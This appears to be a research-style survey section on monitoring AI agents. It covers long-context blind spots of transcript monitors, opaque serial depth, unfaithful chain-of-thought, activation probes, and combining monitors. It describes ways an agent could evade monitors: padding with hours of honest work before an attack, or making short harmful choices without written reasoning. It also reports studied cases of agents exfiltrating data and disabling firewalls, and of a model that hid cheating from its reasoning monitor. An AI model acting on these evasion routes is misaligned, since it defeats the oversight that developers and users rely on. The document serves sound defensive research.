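The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the leading models in early 2026, as monitors. In one test, they added 800,000 tokens of ordinary coding work before transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. The monitors missed the attack 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. In another test, the researchers inserted a command into a real coding session. The command either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. These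 obvious attacks were hardest to detect in the middle of a long transcript.

The monitors recognised such attacks when the transcript stopped right after them, so the misses were caused by the attacks' position in a long text rather than a lack of knowledge. The researchers had told the monitors to begin their answer with the verdict, so if a monitor doesn't reason first, all the evidence must reach a single token position, as it must for a last-token probe. With 500,000 tokens before the firewall attack and 100,000 after it, a monitor without written reasoning caught only 5% of cases. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better.

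Reminders after each tool call to look for malicious actions helped with the obvious attacks, but not with the subtler firewall attacks when they had 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on transcripts with planted one-line attacks greatly improved its detection of similar attacks, but didn't clearly improve its performance on the firewall transcripts.

An agent trying to avoid detection could exploit this by doing honest work for hours before attacking. Each attack in these tests also fit within a short stretch of text. A text monitor would probably do worse at detecting harm that it has to piece together from distant steps.

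### What splitting a transcript gains and loses

The simplest remedy is to show the monitor shorter pieces of the text. Suppose a head gives the harmful line a score advantage of 10 over every other token. The line gets 10% of that head's attention weight in a text of 200,000 tokens, but 69% in a piece of 10,000 tokens.

But the monitor can no longer connect facts in different pieces. In the billing trace, the configuration line and the copy command are 80,000 tokens apart. A monitor that reads 10,000 tokens at a time gets them in separate pieces, and each looks routine on its own. Overlapping pieces don't help unless each is longer than 80,000 tokens.

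The monitor could read every pair of pieces together. Twenty pieces form 190 pairs of 20,000 tokens each, so it would read 3.8 million tokens, 19 times the length of the session. To connect three separate copies of customer data, it would have to read all 1,140 triples, which total 171 times the length of the session.

Splitting a session into more pieces also creates more chances for a false alarm. With twenty pieces and a false alarm rate of 1% per piece, 18% of harmless sessions would set off an alarm if the pieces were independent. Otherwise, the figure could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, depending on how often false alarms occur in the same sessions. Reading every pair of pieces together would require 190 checks instead of twenty.

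Martin and Roger also tested a method that keeps the earlier context. The monitor judges the transcript several times during the session, each time reading everything up to the latest action. A harmful action is therefore near the end of the text in at least one check, and more frequent checks caught more attacks. The monitor can still read the configuration line, but it has to find it among 140,000 tokens.

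### Why hard problems tend to produce written reasoning

When a model writes down an intermediate result, later tokens can read it like any other text. This gets around limits on how much information can reach one position. Schnabel and colleagues studied these limits with their BAPO model, which restricts how many bits and tokens can pass from the earlier part of the input to the later part. They proved that with step-by-step text, 2 bits and 3 tokens at each step are enough to solve any decidable problem, meaning any yes-or-no problem that some computer program always answers correctly in finite time.

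In the proof, the model imitates a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and changes one memory symbol at a time. After each step, the model writes out the machine's whole memory again. Nearly every symbol is copied from the previous version. The symbol that changes depends only on its old value and the machine's current state, so the model needs only a few earlier tokens to write each new one.

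With this method, a calculation with 1,000 steps and 1,000 symbols of memory would take about a million tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* proves a lower limit on how much text some problems need. For majority, triple matching and graph reachability, the reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the input if the bandwidth is fixed. The proof constructs two inputs with different answers and hides the difference between them at every step. If the reasoning is too short, the model writes the same text for both inputs and gives the same answer.

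Other problems need much less text. Following a chain of *k* lookups takes only *k* tokens, even in a very long input. For example, if an alias leads to the south folder and the south folder leads to "public", a few words are enough.

Experiments with reasoning models broadly fit these results. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well on problems that models without reasoning had failed, sometimes using more than 10,000 reasoning tokens. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to chance without reasoning, but with reasoning it was almost always right on inputs of up to 101 items. Its reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the input, and when the researchers limited that reasoning to 50 or 100 words, the model lost part of its gain in accuracy.

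A long calculation over distant facts will therefore tend to leave a written record. The theory doesn't guarantee this, because a real transformer can sometimes compute in one pass what a BAPO can't. For example, the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained learned to compute majority without writing anything. An agent can also skip the calculation. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to use its visible answer to count ones, it often refused to count step by step or jumped straight to a wrong total.

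### Opaque serial depth

The same idea applies to time as well as bandwidth. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it writes a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calls the length of the longest such sequence the opaque serial depth. Operations that run in parallel count as one step. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps: four sums of pairs, then two sums of those results, then a final sum.

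They calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum context lengths. The bound is 4,490 steps for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. For the largest model, doubling the context adds only 20 steps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and a context of *S* tokens:

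$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

With 60 layers and a width of 5,120, this gives a depth of 4,740 steps for a thousand tokens and 5,340 for a million, an increase of only 13%. An agent that works for hours has no more opaque depth than a single pass through the model if it carries information forward only as text, including summaries, saved notes and messages to other agents.

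Other designs can lose this property. In a recurrent layer, each token's memory depends on the previous token's memory, so the depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text. If a model reasons by feeding vectors instead of words back into itself, each step adds the depth of another full pass. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that revises its text over repeated passes. The model's depth is at most 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can understand the intermediate text, and up to 28.6 times if they can't.

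Low depth is reassuring about plans that need a long sequence of dependent steps, but it offers little protection against simple harmful choices. For example, checking whether a folder is public and copying a file there could take just a few of the model's layers, so the agent wouldn't need to write anything about it.

Sheffield and colleagues also count text as readable if the model originally learned to write it by imitating human text, even if later training garbled it. They chose this rule so that a company can calculate the depth before training. A low depth therefore doesn't show that the reasoning is honest or even understandable.

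### When the reasoning leaves out the cause

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that written reasoning is reliable when a model needs it to reach the answer, because the text should then reveal what matters. If the model already has the answer, the text may only be a justification it writes afterwards. In their tests of tasks that required reasoning, monitors caught nearly everything.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found exceptions. In one test, the model Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions for a patient. The researchers kept only cases in which its chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning was below 1%. They then removed one fact about the patient and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right. If $p_1$ is its success rate with the fact and $p_0$ its rate without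 it, the share of correct answers that the fact influenced is at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model almost never used either fact as a reason in its written reasoning.

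The researchers also tested whether the model could have taken these facts into account only at the end. They took reasoning written without the fact, stopped where the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the fact there. This produced only 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine, so most of the influence must have come through the reasoning, even though the text didn't mention the fact. Bürger and colleagues suspect that reasoning becomes reliable only if the model has to spend many consecutive steps on the fact the monitor is looking for. Similarly, an agent might need pages of reasoning to fix the billing export but never mention why it prefers the south folder.

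Probes can sometimes detect a model's answer before it appears in the written reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes with attention pooling to predict the final answers of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, long before a text monitor found it in the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions where the models needed the reasoning more, the probe and the text monitor improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than guessing, because no single token reliably contained the answer.

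Training can also make reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. When this pressure was strong, the model kept cheating at coding tasks, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intent. A developer who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model had improved.

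Written reasoning is also less dependable for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's report of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI says Astra could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, but that the evidence comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to do so. It found no sign that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. The cause is unclear. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, although OpenAI puts Astra's depth at less than twice that of GPT-4.

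### Combining the three sources

Monitors that read activations, written reasoning or the full transcript fail in partly different cases. The table compares them on versions of the billing trace, assuming the developer saves the whole session.

| What the agent does | Activations | Written reasoning | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks south because it is public, and writes this down | can show the reason | states the reason | contains the reason and both steps |
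| Picks south because it is public, without writing why | can show the reason | silent | contains both steps |
| Picks south by chance, without retrieving the configuration line | no link at the command | silent | contains both steps |
| Makes three separate copies, without working out what they reveal | perhaps no sign of the combination | silent | contains all three steps |

Activations are most useful when a model doesn't state its reason, and they may remain useful if models stop writing out their reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that reason in words with models that reason in vectors, all trained to rely on hints. A probe on the answer's activations was the most consistent way to detect this reliance in both kinds of model. Reading the written reasoning worked about as well in mathematics, where a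 hinted answer often didn't match the calculation, but not in question answering. The models had only about a billion parameters and their reasoning was short, so the result may not hold for long agent sessions.

Only the full transcript is sure to contain the evidence in the last two rows, and the monitor has to connect the steps itself. It could do this in its own written reasoning by adding a line to a list of public folders and copied data after each tool call, then comparing each new action with the list. At 20 tokens per line, a session with 300 tool calls would produce a list of 6,000 tokens, short enough to read as a whole. The list could grow with the session, unlike the fixed-size memory of a recurrent probe.

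The monitor would still have to decide what to write down. A folder that becomes public is an obvious thing to record, but a list of postcodes in a particular row order may not seem worth noting until the birth dates appear in the same order 40,000 tokens later. If the monitor leaves out the row order, it has to go back to the original transcript, which it will do only if something in the later step looks suspicious.

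Adding monitors also increases false alarms. If three monitors each flag 1% of harmless sessions and any one flag raises an alarm, together they flag up to 3%. Requiring flags from two monitors would reduce false alarms but miss cases that are detectable from only one source. A developer can instead send every flagged session to a stronger reviewer, as OpenAI does after its probes, but the reviewer won't see sessions that no monitor flagged.
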